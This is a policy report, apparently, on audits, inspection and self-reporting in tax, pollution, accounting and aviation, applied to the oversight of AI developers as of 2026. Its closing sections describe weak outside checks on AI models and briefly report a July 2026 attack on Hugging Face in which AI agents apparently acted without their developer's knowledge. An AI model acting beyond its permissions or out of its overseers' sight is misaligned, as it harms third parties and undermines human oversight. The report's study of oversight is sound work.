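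Advani and colleagues conclude that an audit mainly gives the authority information. Once the authority knows a pensioner's income, the pensioner can't plausibly report half as much the next year, but a plumber can, because plumbers do have bad years. The estimates for individual types of income are noisy. When the researchers compared different incomes of the same person, the audit's effect lasted longer on the more stable income in eight of ten pairings, which would happen about one time in twenty by chance.

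If this explanation is right, an audit constrains people only while its findings still describe them. An AI developer's systems change within weeks, so they are more like the plumber's income than the pension. An auditor who relied on this effect would have to return often.

Audits can also teach people the rules. *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* (Hebous, Jia and colleagues, 2023) studied random audits of one item on Norwegian tax returns. When auditors found an error, the taxpayer complied better for six years, despite paying no penalty. In Denmark, auditors recorded whether they thought an error was deliberate, and *Tax Audits* (Christiansen, 2024) used these judgments to compare self-employed people in more than 17,000 random audits. Those judged to have made honest mistakes paid extra tax over five years worth 340% of the original correction, while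 those judged to be deliberate evaders hardly changed.

The firm in an inspection game evades deliberately, so the Danish result suggests that a single audit is unlikely to reform it. The British evidence is more encouraging, because people penalised there also reported more afterwards, and some of them had presumably evaded on purpose.

### When the auditor finds nothing

In the experiments described in the last section, people became less honest after an audit cleared them. Field studies have produced conflicting results on whether this happens outside the laboratory. The table compares the British random audits with ordinary American ones, where the IRS chose whom to audit.

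| Taxpayers | Choice of taxpayer | What they reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| British, found in error | Random | More likely to report higher tax, even four years later |
| British, found correct | Random | No change |
| American self-employed, extra tax assessed | By the IRS | Income 64% higher after one year, 44% higher after three |
| American self-employed, no extra tax assessed | By the IRS | Income 15% lower after one year, 21% lower after three |

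The American figures come from *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2019), which compared 2,453 audited people with similar people the IRS had not audited. The researchers suggest that an audit that seems disproportionate may erode trust and, with it, the willingness to pay. Alternatively, some of the audited people may have cheated and learned that an auditor can miss it.

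Income may also fall after an audit for reasons unrelated to the audit. The IRS may audit a return because it contains an unusual item, which may turn out to be genuine. If that item was a one-off gain, income would have fallen the next year even without an audit. Beer and colleagues matched people on earlier income and the IRS's own risk score, but an experienced examiner also looks at a return before an audit goes ahead, and the matching can't capture everything the examiner sees.

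An earlier British study by Gemmell and Ratto found a decline among people whom random audits had cleared, but it compared them with a general group that included people an audit would have caught. Advani and colleagues made a better comparison, with people whom the authority would audit and clear in a later year, and the decline disappeared. The case that a clean audit makes honest people less compliant is therefore weak, at least for random audits.

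The form of the audit seems to matter too. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) looked at about 380,000 self-employed Americans. An audit in person raised reported tax by 21% to 42% over the next two years, depending on when it began. People who received an audit letter before they had filed their next return reported 3% less tax in the first year and 6% less in the second. Those who received the letter later reported 26% more on their next return. Beer and colleagues could not explain the difference.

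An audit by mail costs the IRS $564 and an audit in person costs $6,418, which helps explain why about 85% of American tax audits are now done by mail. But four in ten recipients never reply, and in a survey, most people who had been audited by mail said they had not been audited. An inspection is unlikely to change what people believe about the inspector if they don't notice it.

### Companies that became more aggressive

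The firms in the models resemble companies more than individual taxpayers, and the best-known study of companies found that audits backfired. In *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2015), American corporations gradually became more aggressive about reducing their tax for a few years after an audit, then sharply less aggressive. The study measured this by the effective tax rate, which is tax paid as a share of earnings. In a preliminary draft from 2012, the rate fell 7% to 9% in the first year and 17% to 21% by the fifth. These figures are only a rough guide, because they differ between parts of the draft.

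DeBacker and colleagues think the companies were calculating their risk of another audit. In their account, a company expects the auditors to stay away for a while, and each year without a visit makes it more confident that the IRS doesn't consider it a high risk. After about five years, it starts to expect them back. The draft reports that the chance of another audit did rise with the time since the last one. This is what Achim and Knoepfle's model predicts for the period of blind trust after a clean inspection. Slides from a 2013 talk on the study add that companies became more aggressive after auditors raised their tax bills, perhaps because the companies discovered how small the penalties were.

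The IRS did not choose these companies at random, and the result depends heavily on how the study accounts for that. In a simple comparison, audited companies paid higher tax rates, because the IRS audits large companies more often and large companies pay more. When DeBacker and colleagues compared each company with itself at other times, audits were associated with lower tax rates. This method removes lasting differences between companies but not temporary ones. If a company was audited in an unusually profitable year and then had a worse one, its tax rate could fall without any change in its attitude. A lower tax rate can also be legal.

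Later work suggests the opposite. Duke University's *Understanding Corporate Tax Audits* (2024) describes a study in which companies avoided less tax for at least three years from the start of an audit, including after the auditors had left. DeBacker and colleagues used the period before an audit closed as their baseline, which may partly explain the conflicting results. Until researchers follow large companies after random audits, it is unclear even whether audits usually lead them to avoid less tax or more.

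Audits can also raise average compliance without changing any firm's behaviour, if the least compliant firms close. Texas McCombs' *Audits Can Bring Bad News or Benefits to Small Businesses* reports on 2,508 small American corporations that the IRS picked at random. Among those that had underpaid, the survival rate was 2.7 to 12.6 percentage points lower after an audit, depending on how the researchers measured survival. Audits seem to hurt larger companies too. Bayes Business School's *Tax audits cast a lingering chill over targeted firms, study suggests* reports that companies cut investment by 3.2% during an audit and by 4.1% in the three years after it.

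### One mill's fine and its neighbours

Tax researchers can see what people report but rarely what they hide. Compliance is easier to observe at American paper mills because the law requires them to measure and report their water pollution every month, whether or not an inspector comes. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) used these reports to study what happened after a state agency or a regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined a mill. Their data covered 217 large mills under 23 authorities between 1988 and 1996.

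In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation at mills across the state fell by about 64%. In the second year it was about 27% lower, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others, and including its extra response raises the first-year figure to 67%. Most of the benefit therefore came from mills that had not been fined but had seen another mill in the state fined.

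This is residual deterrence among real firms, and it fades much as it does in Dilmé and Garrett's model. The average fine came more than five months after the violation, and Shimshack and Ward found that bad spells died out within about three, so the fall in violations after a fine is unlikely to be just the end of a bad spell. However, an agency under a tougher director might have issued a fine and also become stricter in ways not recorded in the data, in which case the mills were reacting to more than the fine. The study also doesn't show whether the mills judged the new risk correctly or overreacted to the news.

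These large percentages are based on small numbers. The authorities issued only 24 fines for 423 violations, and 15 of the 23 authorities issued none. An average state had about two violations a year, so a 64% reduction means one or two fewer a year. The average fine was $48,000, which is a small amount if one fine reduces violations that much throughout a state.

Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on neighbouring mills. This is a problem for the enforcement pyramid, which relies on such measures to settle most cases before fines are necessary. One more inspection in the past year reduced violations, but much less than a fine did. By contrast, Laplante and Rilstone (1996) found that both inspections and the threat of them strongly reduced pollution from paper mills in Quebec. The American mills already had about one inspection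 a year, and inspectors had to discuss their plans with the managers beforehand, so the mills may have learned little from an extra visit.

A mill might respond to a neighbour's fine by hiding its own violations, which could undermine the result. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations in months when an inspector was present and found no clear difference, even in the year after a fine. This may be because managers who falsify a report can go to prison.

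If AI developers behave like the mills, a regulator could change what they all do without fining each one. Developers would hear about a penalty against a rival within hours. But the regulator would lose most of this effect if it didn't publish the order, because the other developers wouldn't know what the rival had done wrong.

### Inspecting by past record

The leniency schemes described earlier require a regulator to treat firms differently according to their record. Helland (1998), in *The Enforcement Of Pollution Control Laws*, found that American agencies do this. They were more likely to inspect a firm for one quarter after a violation. Shimshack and Ward (2002) describe Helland's evidence as showing such targeting for only a small subset of firms. A one-quarter penalty period is forgiving, but the threat is probably too mild to explain high compliance by itself. The economic situation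 of the surrounding community also influenced inspections.

The EPA's escalating penalties for repeat air polluters are a stronger threat. To estimate their effect, Blundell and colleagues built a model of plants deciding when to invest in cleaner equipment, fitted it to enforcement data, and calculated what would happen if the EPA ignored past records. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would be 164% higher. To keep damage at its actual level, the EPA would have to collect about six times as much in fines.

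These figures are the strongest support yet for Harrington's idea that records give regulators leverage, but they come from a simulation of dropping escalation, which the EPA never did. The simulation also assumes that plant managers look ahead and know how their plant's record will affect it. If managers think only about this year's budget, escalation will matter less.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. They doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random too. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own visits because officials already knew roughly which plants were worst and went there. Some of the plants officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits a year,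 while half of all plants got fewer than one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a visit chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as a random one.

The result shows that the value of another inspection depends on who is inspected, and that an experienced regulator's suspicions can be worth acting on. It does not show that inspections don't work. A new regulator of AI developers has no such experience, so it would lose less than an experienced one by inspecting at random at first.

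### Inspectors who show trust

None of these studies measured whether the regulator trusted the firm or how the firm felt about it. Research on cooperative enforcement comes closer. In 1991, Scholz tested his earlier model of flexible treatment on American workplace safety. He compared states and found that enforcement reduced injuries more where it was more cooperative. In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found that Australian nursing homes later complied better if their managers felt that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy.

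Both findings could mean that trust produces compliance, but they fit the reverse just as well, because inspectors trust firms that already comply or seem about to. Comparing homes with the same earlier record only partly solves this problem. An inspector who talks to a manager for an hour can often tell whether the manager means to fix things, and may show trust for that reason. In that case, the home would have improved under a less trusting inspector too. The same problem arises between states, since an agency can more easily be flexible where employers take safety seriously and the few bad ones stand out.

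The nursing home results may also be biased because compliance was defined by inspectors' ratings. Inspectors who had come to like a home might have recorded fewer faults the next time. Scholz's study is less prone to this bias because it counted injuries, which don't depend directly on an inspector's opinion.

An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning firms to friendly or formal inspectors, but none of the field studies here did so. The idea that trust improves compliance therefore rests mainly on theory and on laboratory work with imaginary tax authorities. Distrust is similarly hard to interpret, because a regulator's hostility to a firm with a poor record may be a cause of that record or a reaction to it.

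### Has anyone observed the trap?

No field study described here documents a stable trap of mutual distrust and low compliance. Most found that compliance rose after contact with the authority and then drifted back. Where it fell, the decline was either temporary or not tracked long enough to tell. The American companies became less aggressive again after about five years. The self-employed Americans who owed no extra tax were still reporting less after three years, and the gap had grown, but Beer and colleagues did not follow them beyond that.

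Gujarat comes closest to a trap, because pollution stayed high there despite strict rules and frequent visits. But the regulator kept inspecting the plants it distrusted most, and those visits reduced pollution. In the United States, a trap might have developed under the 15 authorities that never fined a paper mill for these violations in nine years. An outsider would see the same absence of fines during Dilmé and Garrett's crime wave. But across all 23 authorities, only slightly more than 2% of mills were in violation in an average month. If a tenth of the mills had been violating constantly, the figure would have been at least 10%.

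This evidence against the trap is weaker than it may seem. The tax studies follow people after a single audit, and Advani and colleagues had too few people with a second audit to study repeated contact. All of the evidence also comes from authorities active enough to keep records and share them with researchers. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, a regulator that has lost all trust in a firm stops inspecting it, so the worst relationships would leave no inspection results to study. To find them, researchers would need a measure of compliance that doesn't depend on the regulator, such as monthly discharge reports or air monitors near a plant.

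## Field evidence on hired auditors and self-reporting

A regulator that distrusts a firm can rely on private auditors to check it, as many countries do. Some regulators also offer firms lower penalties for reporting their own violations. Both arrangements save the regulator work, but it then has to judge whether the reports it receives are truthful. In Gujarat, the site of the last section's inspection experiment, researchers also tested auditors' honesty by sending a second team to measure the same pollution.

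### Auditors chosen by the plants they check

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to get a yearly audit, because government inspections were seen as failing. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send the results to the regulator. An auditor who reported honestly on a dirty plant risked losing the customer. The scheme had safeguards on paper. For example, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports.

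*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how badly audits worked when plants paid their own auditors. A proper audit of a typical plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, or about $800, but plants paid an average of 24,000. Auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them, but lost the case.

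In the last section, we found no documented case of a stable trap between a regulator and the firms it inspects, but this audit system comes close to one between a regulator and auditors. The regulator ignored the reports because it expected them to be false, and auditors had little reason to pay for measurements that the regulator would ignore. The system had been running for 13 years when the researchers intervened, though nobody had measured how inaccurate the early reports were.

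### The Gujarat experiment

In 2009 the researchers and the regulator changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't choose a lenient one. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover a proper audit. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

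Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. The table compares their readings with the auditors'. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

| Share of readings | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants within the limit, old rules | 85% | 56% |
| All pollutants within the limit, new rules | 67% | 62% |
| Airborne particles just below the limit, old rules | 73% | 19% |
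| Airborne particles just below the limit, new rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut this by about four-fifths. Many false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a perfect score. Some auditors kept reporting such readings under the new rules.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. The same firm reported compliance less often at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. A regulator can apparently get fairly honest reports from firms that are filing false ones elsewhere.

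About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own pollution readings at the plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower where the new rules had applied, mainly because the dirtiest plants had reduced their water pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because they made an honest report dangerous only for a very dirty plant. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power for over 70% of readings more than ten times the limit, but for less than 10% of readings just above the limit.

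The pollution estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because other samples from the same plants were also bad. Better auditors also can't help at plants that skip the audit. About three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, under either set of rules, and the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely to skip it under the old rules.

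### Which change made the difference?

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some to fail alone. An auditor who gets higher pay but no back-checks can keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the plant. With back-checks alone, plants can still hire the most lenient auditor. Random assignment alone doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for laboratory tests.

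The timing of the changes suggests that paying auditors for accuracy may have helped. At plants under the new rules, the pollution that auditors reported fell during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when accuracy pay began. There was no such jump at the other plants. But more audit firms also joined the scheme that year, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks helped, because among plants under the old rules, reports were more accurate if one of the auditor's readings had recently been checked.

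In the simulated market for AI auditors described earlier, vigilance pay worked only if the government discovered many of the violations that auditors missed. In Gujarat, checking one reading in five was enough. These back-checks could reveal a careless auditor even at a clean plant, because they compared the auditor's readings with repeat readings and didn't depend on discovering a missed violation.

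The scheme seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues estimate that it cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, although they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the results might weaken over time if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. For more complicated audits, they suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year, because learning a client's books takes time.

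### Inspecting the accountants

Companies also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. Until the early 2000s, American audit firms reviewed each other's work. A summary of the research published by LSE reports that reviewers were more likely to give a bad review to a direct competitor, and that firms changed reviewers after getting a bad review. Reviewers therefore had the same conflict of interest as auditors, since the firms they checked could replace them.

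As Hilary and Lennox (2005) explain, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 out of concern that self-regulation had failed to protect investors from poor audits. The board now inspects audit firms, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. The reform therefore resembles Gujarat's back-checks, but without the random assignment or central payment used there.

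Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used share prices to test whether investors trusted company accounts more as a result. If investors believe a company's accounts, surprising earnings should move its share price more. After inspections began, this reaction grew by almost 20% relative to the reaction for foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board wasn't yet inspecting. Other parts of the 2002 law could have had the same effect, so the researchers also studied small auditors, whose first inspections were spread over three years. The reaction grew for these auditors' clients too. Two of the three researchers had held positions at the board. The result concerns what investors believed, which may differ from the quality of the audits.

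Some governments don't allow American inspectors into their countries. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that foreign auditors open to inspection did better work than those shielded from it. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign auditors' clients in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States. Audits of these companies also improved after their auditor's first inspection, by more than the threat of an inspection could explain. This suggests that auditors changed how they worked in general, not only on the files that inspectors would see.

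Audits improved, but Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, conclude that the public knew less about the quality of audit firms under the new system than under peer review. They found that companies choosing an auditor made little use of the board's reports, because the board keeps some of the most useful findings confidential. Companies had learned more from peer review reports, which the board itself used to decide which weak firms to inspect in its first round.

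The board's recent results show why this matters. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports the following changes in this share.

| Year of inspection | Four largest firms together | Ernst & Young |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
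| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

The earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025. Before the latest reports came out, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the board, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. The blog post suggests that the board or the commission removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, but describes this as speculation. The firms may instead have improved, or inspectors may have picked easier audits. The law keeps draft reports secret, so investors can't tell whether their trust in these auditors is justified.

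### A discount for confessing

Under self-reporting, a firm that admits a violation pays a smaller penalty than one that an inspector catches. In the first section's example, a violation saved the firm 10, the chance of an inspection was one in five and the fine was 100. A violator that keeps quiet therefore expects to pay 20, and it will confess if the penalty for confessing is lower than that. But if that penalty is below 10, the firm can break the rule on purpose, confess and still profit. The penalty for confessing must therefore be between 10 and 20.

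Economists have studied this bargain since a 1994 paper by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell. Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, summarises their result. If confessing costs a firm as much as it would expect to pay by keeping quiet, deterrence is unchanged and the regulator saves the cost of inspecting firms that confess. In later models, firms that confess also clean up the damage, whereas silent ones do so only if caught.

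The bargain still depends on inspections. If the firm thinks the chance of one is only 1 in 20, it expects to pay 5 if it keeps quiet. No penalty for confessing is then both low enough to make the firm confess and high enough to deter deliberate violations. A regulator that has lost credibility with firms can't regain it just by inviting confessions.

The EPA has offered such a bargain since 1995 under its Audit Policy. It waives the punitive part of the fine but still collects whatever the firm gained from the violation, so deliberate violations aren't profitable. The firm must find the fault through its own systematic checks, report it within 21 days and before the EPA announces an inspection, and normally correct it within 60 days. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, note that a firm that finds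 a fault by chance can still get 75% off the punitive part.

Critics object that the policy is only a guideline, so a firm that reports its own violation has no enforceable right to the reduced penalty. In practice, the EPA waived the entire penalty in 97% of the disclosures from 2001 to 2005 for which Stafford had data, which were 70% of the total. Since the agency is supposed to collect any gain from a violation, this suggests that most of the violations had saved the firms little or nothing.

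Pfaff and Sanchirico came to a similar conclusion by comparing early disclosures with violations that the EPA had found through its usual enforcement. Firms mostly disclosed faults in reporting and record-keeping, and less often excess emissions. This could be good if companies that check themselves have already fixed their larger problems. But they may be keeping quiet about those problems, and Pfaff and Sanchirico speculate that some firms confess to small faults to cover up others. The disclosures alone can't show which is more common.

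*Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that the authorities had caught. Large companies were more likely to use it, again mostly for breaches of reporting rules, and there was no evidence that inspections encouraged companies to use it. But research on individual facilities by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that a recent inspection made a facility more likely to confess, so the effect of inspections is still in dispute. Few firms use the policy. In 2005, about 1,500 of the 1.1 million facilities that the EPA regulated disclosed a violation, while officials inspected or evaluated 21,000.

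### When self-policing led to real improvement

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to see which ones kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep them when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and when they had made the promises without an explicit threat of sanctions.

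These two findings are consistent if a threat leads some firms to volunteer only to escape it, while regularly inspected firms are reminded that officials would notice if they did nothing. But the facilities weren't assigned to these conditions at random. Those that volunteered without a threat may have planned to improve anyway, in which case removing the threat elsewhere would achieve little.

Facilities with a poor record, which a regulator has most reason to distrust, were much less likely to follow through on their promises to police themselves. This makes self-policing less likely to help a regulator escape mutual distrust. Short and Toffel conclude that self-policing can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

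### Confessions that buy fewer inspections

A firm may also report its own violations in the hope of being inspected less. Stafford found in earlier work that facilities that disclosed a violation were less likely to be inspected afterwards. Her 2008 model adds this reward to Harrington's scheme of lenient and strict inspection groups. It also distinguishes accidents, such as a leaking tank, from deliberate violations, such as sending hazardous waste to an ordinary landfill.

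In the model, lighter inspection for firms that confess leads them to look for accidents, report them and clean up more often. It can increase or reduce deliberate violations. A firm with high compliance costs complies in the strict group only if passing an inspection gives it a good chance of returning to the lenient group. If the regulator grants that chance only to firms that have also reported their accidents, the firm will both report them and comply.

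If a firm can leave the strict group immediately by confessing to a small fault, such as a late form, it no longer has to comply to get out. It therefore violates all the time, whereas under the original scheme it at least complied while in the strict group. A regulator can avoid this by still requiring a clean inspection before a firm that confesses can leave. It can also make confessing costly. In Achim and Knoepfle's model of voluntary disclosure, covered earlier, a firm that admits a violation escapes inspection but pays fines until it reports that it is back in compliance, at which point inspections resume.

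### Reporting to someone who can't punish

Aviation has tried another solution, in which one body receives the reports and a different one punishes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached pilots at other airlines.

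The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots had to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, pilots have sent their reports to NASA, which has no power over them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it has learned. The FAA has promised not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. If it learns of an unintentional violation in some other way, it generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years.

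The FAA gives up punishing some careless pilots in return for learning about dangers it would otherwise miss. This works best for honest mistakes, which penalties would do little to prevent. No one has tested the system in a randomized trial, and voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, since pilots choose what to report. The system also relies on individuals describing their own errors, and a company that had decided to cut corners would have less reason to report itself. In an industry with only a few firms, removing names from the reports would do little to hide who sent them.

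### Boeing's own certifiers

The FAA has been less successful at delegating the approval of new aircraft. It lets the manufacturer's employees certify parts of a design on its behalf. Achim and Knoepfle open their work on disclosure with this example. They write that the FAA relied more and more on manufacturers from the early 2000s to save money, and that by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work.

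Around that time Boeing was introducing the 737 MAX, a new version of the 737 with larger engines. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could correct its flight. The software contributed to two crashes within five months, which killed 346 people and grounded the plane for 20 months.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established procedure for the approval. But the FAA misunderstood the software and didn't have a full picture of Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance didn't deal adequately with adding new technology to an existing model, and poor communication made matters worse. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. However, according to Insurance Journal's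 *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021), it still didn't thoroughly oversee the Boeing employees who approve designs, and it was short of engineers.

After an investigation, a House committee judged the FAA more harshly and blamed the accidents largely on "grossly insufficient oversight". In a statement on the inspector general's report, House Transportation Committee Democrats (2021) called the plane's approval an indictment of the whole process and urged the FAA to carry out a new aircraft certification law without delay.

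Boeing's certifiers were its employees, so they were more closely tied to the company than Gujarat's auditors were to the plants. The FAA could have compensated by checking the most important assessments itself, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings, but that requires engineers who understand the design. An agency that delegates so it can employ fewer engineers may no longer be able to tell whether the delegation is working.

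This is a single case, known because it ended in disaster, so it can't show how often delegation fails. But it weakens the argument that a company's own interest in safety is enough. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to get the software right, since the grounding led to operating losses of more than $20 billion. A larger fine would probably have added little to that incentive. The FAA needed to know what the software could do before the plane carried passengers.

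## The record so far between AI developers and those who check them

An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA approves its design. No American law requires similar approval for an AI model, so anyone who wants to check one depends on the developer's consent or on laws that mostly require written reports. The table shows the main arrangements as of December 2026.

| Arrangement | What the developer does | What outsiders see | Largest penalty |
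|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Sets up internal controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Whatever the company shows its auditor | None |
| Federal order, June 2026 | May give the government a model 30 days before release | The unreleased model | None |
| Tests by the UK and US government institutes | Agrees to tests before release | The model, and sometimes its written reasoning and internal documents | None |
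| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publishes a safety framework and reports critical incidents within 15 days | Written reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publishes and follows a safety framework, and reports critical incidents within 72 hours | Written reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, fines possible from August 2026 | Assesses and reduces serious risks, and reports serious incidents | Documents, and the model itself if the European Commission asks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

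Under the accord, the six signatories have until December 31 to hire the auditor, form the internal team and announce how they will keep their models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. CNA reports that they also promised to have minimum standards for these controls by January 31, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. But nobody outside the companies has to check that any of this happens. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord names no supervising agency, sets no qualifications for auditors and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. Even Gujarat's old rules required auditors to send their reports to a regulator.

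The federal order of June is voluntary too. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), it asks for 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. However, the institutes can't order developers to fix the problems they find.

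The state laws carry small penalties. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and *New York RAISE Act*, both states place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that. In the second section's example, a fine smaller than the gain from a violation deterred nobody, even when inspection was certain. Releasing a major model a few weeks late could easily cost a developer more than $1 million, so these fines probably matter only in combination with other losses, such as bad publicity.

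The European Commission has much stronger powers on paper. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, it can demand documents, test a model and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. A developer with a turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million. But the Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, so it has had little time to use that power.

More rules take effect in January. Illinois will require independent safety audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York has opened a research centre to evaluate models and help review companies' safety frameworks. In November, before the RAISE Act took effect, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law.

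### The promises of 2023

Before the 2026 accord, AI companies had already promised a president that they would let outsiders test their models. A first group, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made that promise to the Biden administration in July 2023, and also promised to share information and develop ways to detect AI-generated content. Others joined later, and by late 2024 at least 16 companies had signed, including five of the six that signed the 2026 accord.

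FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites a mid-2024 review that found companies had made progress on adversarial testing, cybersecurity and watermarking. They had done less to report publicly what their systems could do or to give third parties a way to report problems. The companies had therefore made more progress on measures they could carry out in private than on those that would have helped outsiders check them.

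After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises to the Biden White House. Only Inflection AI, Scale AI and Nvidia clearly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and OpenAI said it was committed to working with the new administration. These answers don't show that anyone broke a promise. Many of the promises covered work the companies would probably have done anyway, so it is hard to credit the White House with the progress.

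The theory of repeated games would predict that AI developers would do little to keep promises made to an administration that was about to leave, since they faced no penalty for breaking them and would get no reward from its successor for keeping them.

### Access by private contract

Outside assessment continued under contracts between developers and evaluators. Brundage and colleagues describe how it worked at the end of 2025. The contracts were confidential, and developers could substantially influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what the evaluator published. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. They tested a model once, and companies frequently changed their systems afterwards without inviting them back. Some company reports published with new models mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, so readers couldn't ask them what they had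 done.

Evaluators also depended on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Their position resembled that of the Gujarat auditors, though some evaluators, such as METR, take no payment from companies for their assessments. But they can still lose access, and without it they have nothing to publish.

In better examples, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its own models might commit sabotage, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first assessments to reach the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose.

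The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much a developer can control even when it cooperates. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and could redact any non-public information except a description of the terms. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish only thirty word for word.

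However, the investigators' access grew as the work went on. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises. When they questioned in their first report how OpenAI had put the data together, the company invited them back for two more days. After they pointed out in a second report that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and provided a more comprehensive set of transcripts. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts. In this case, criticism led to more access, which is the closest thing to growing trust in the record so far.

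The report did not answer the state of California's main question, which was what OpenAI knew and when, because the company and the investigators had agreed to leave that out. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had hardly dealt with OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

### A breach that the developer didn't notice

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI at first had nothing to hide because it didn't know what its models were doing, whereas people usually suspect AI developers of hiding things.

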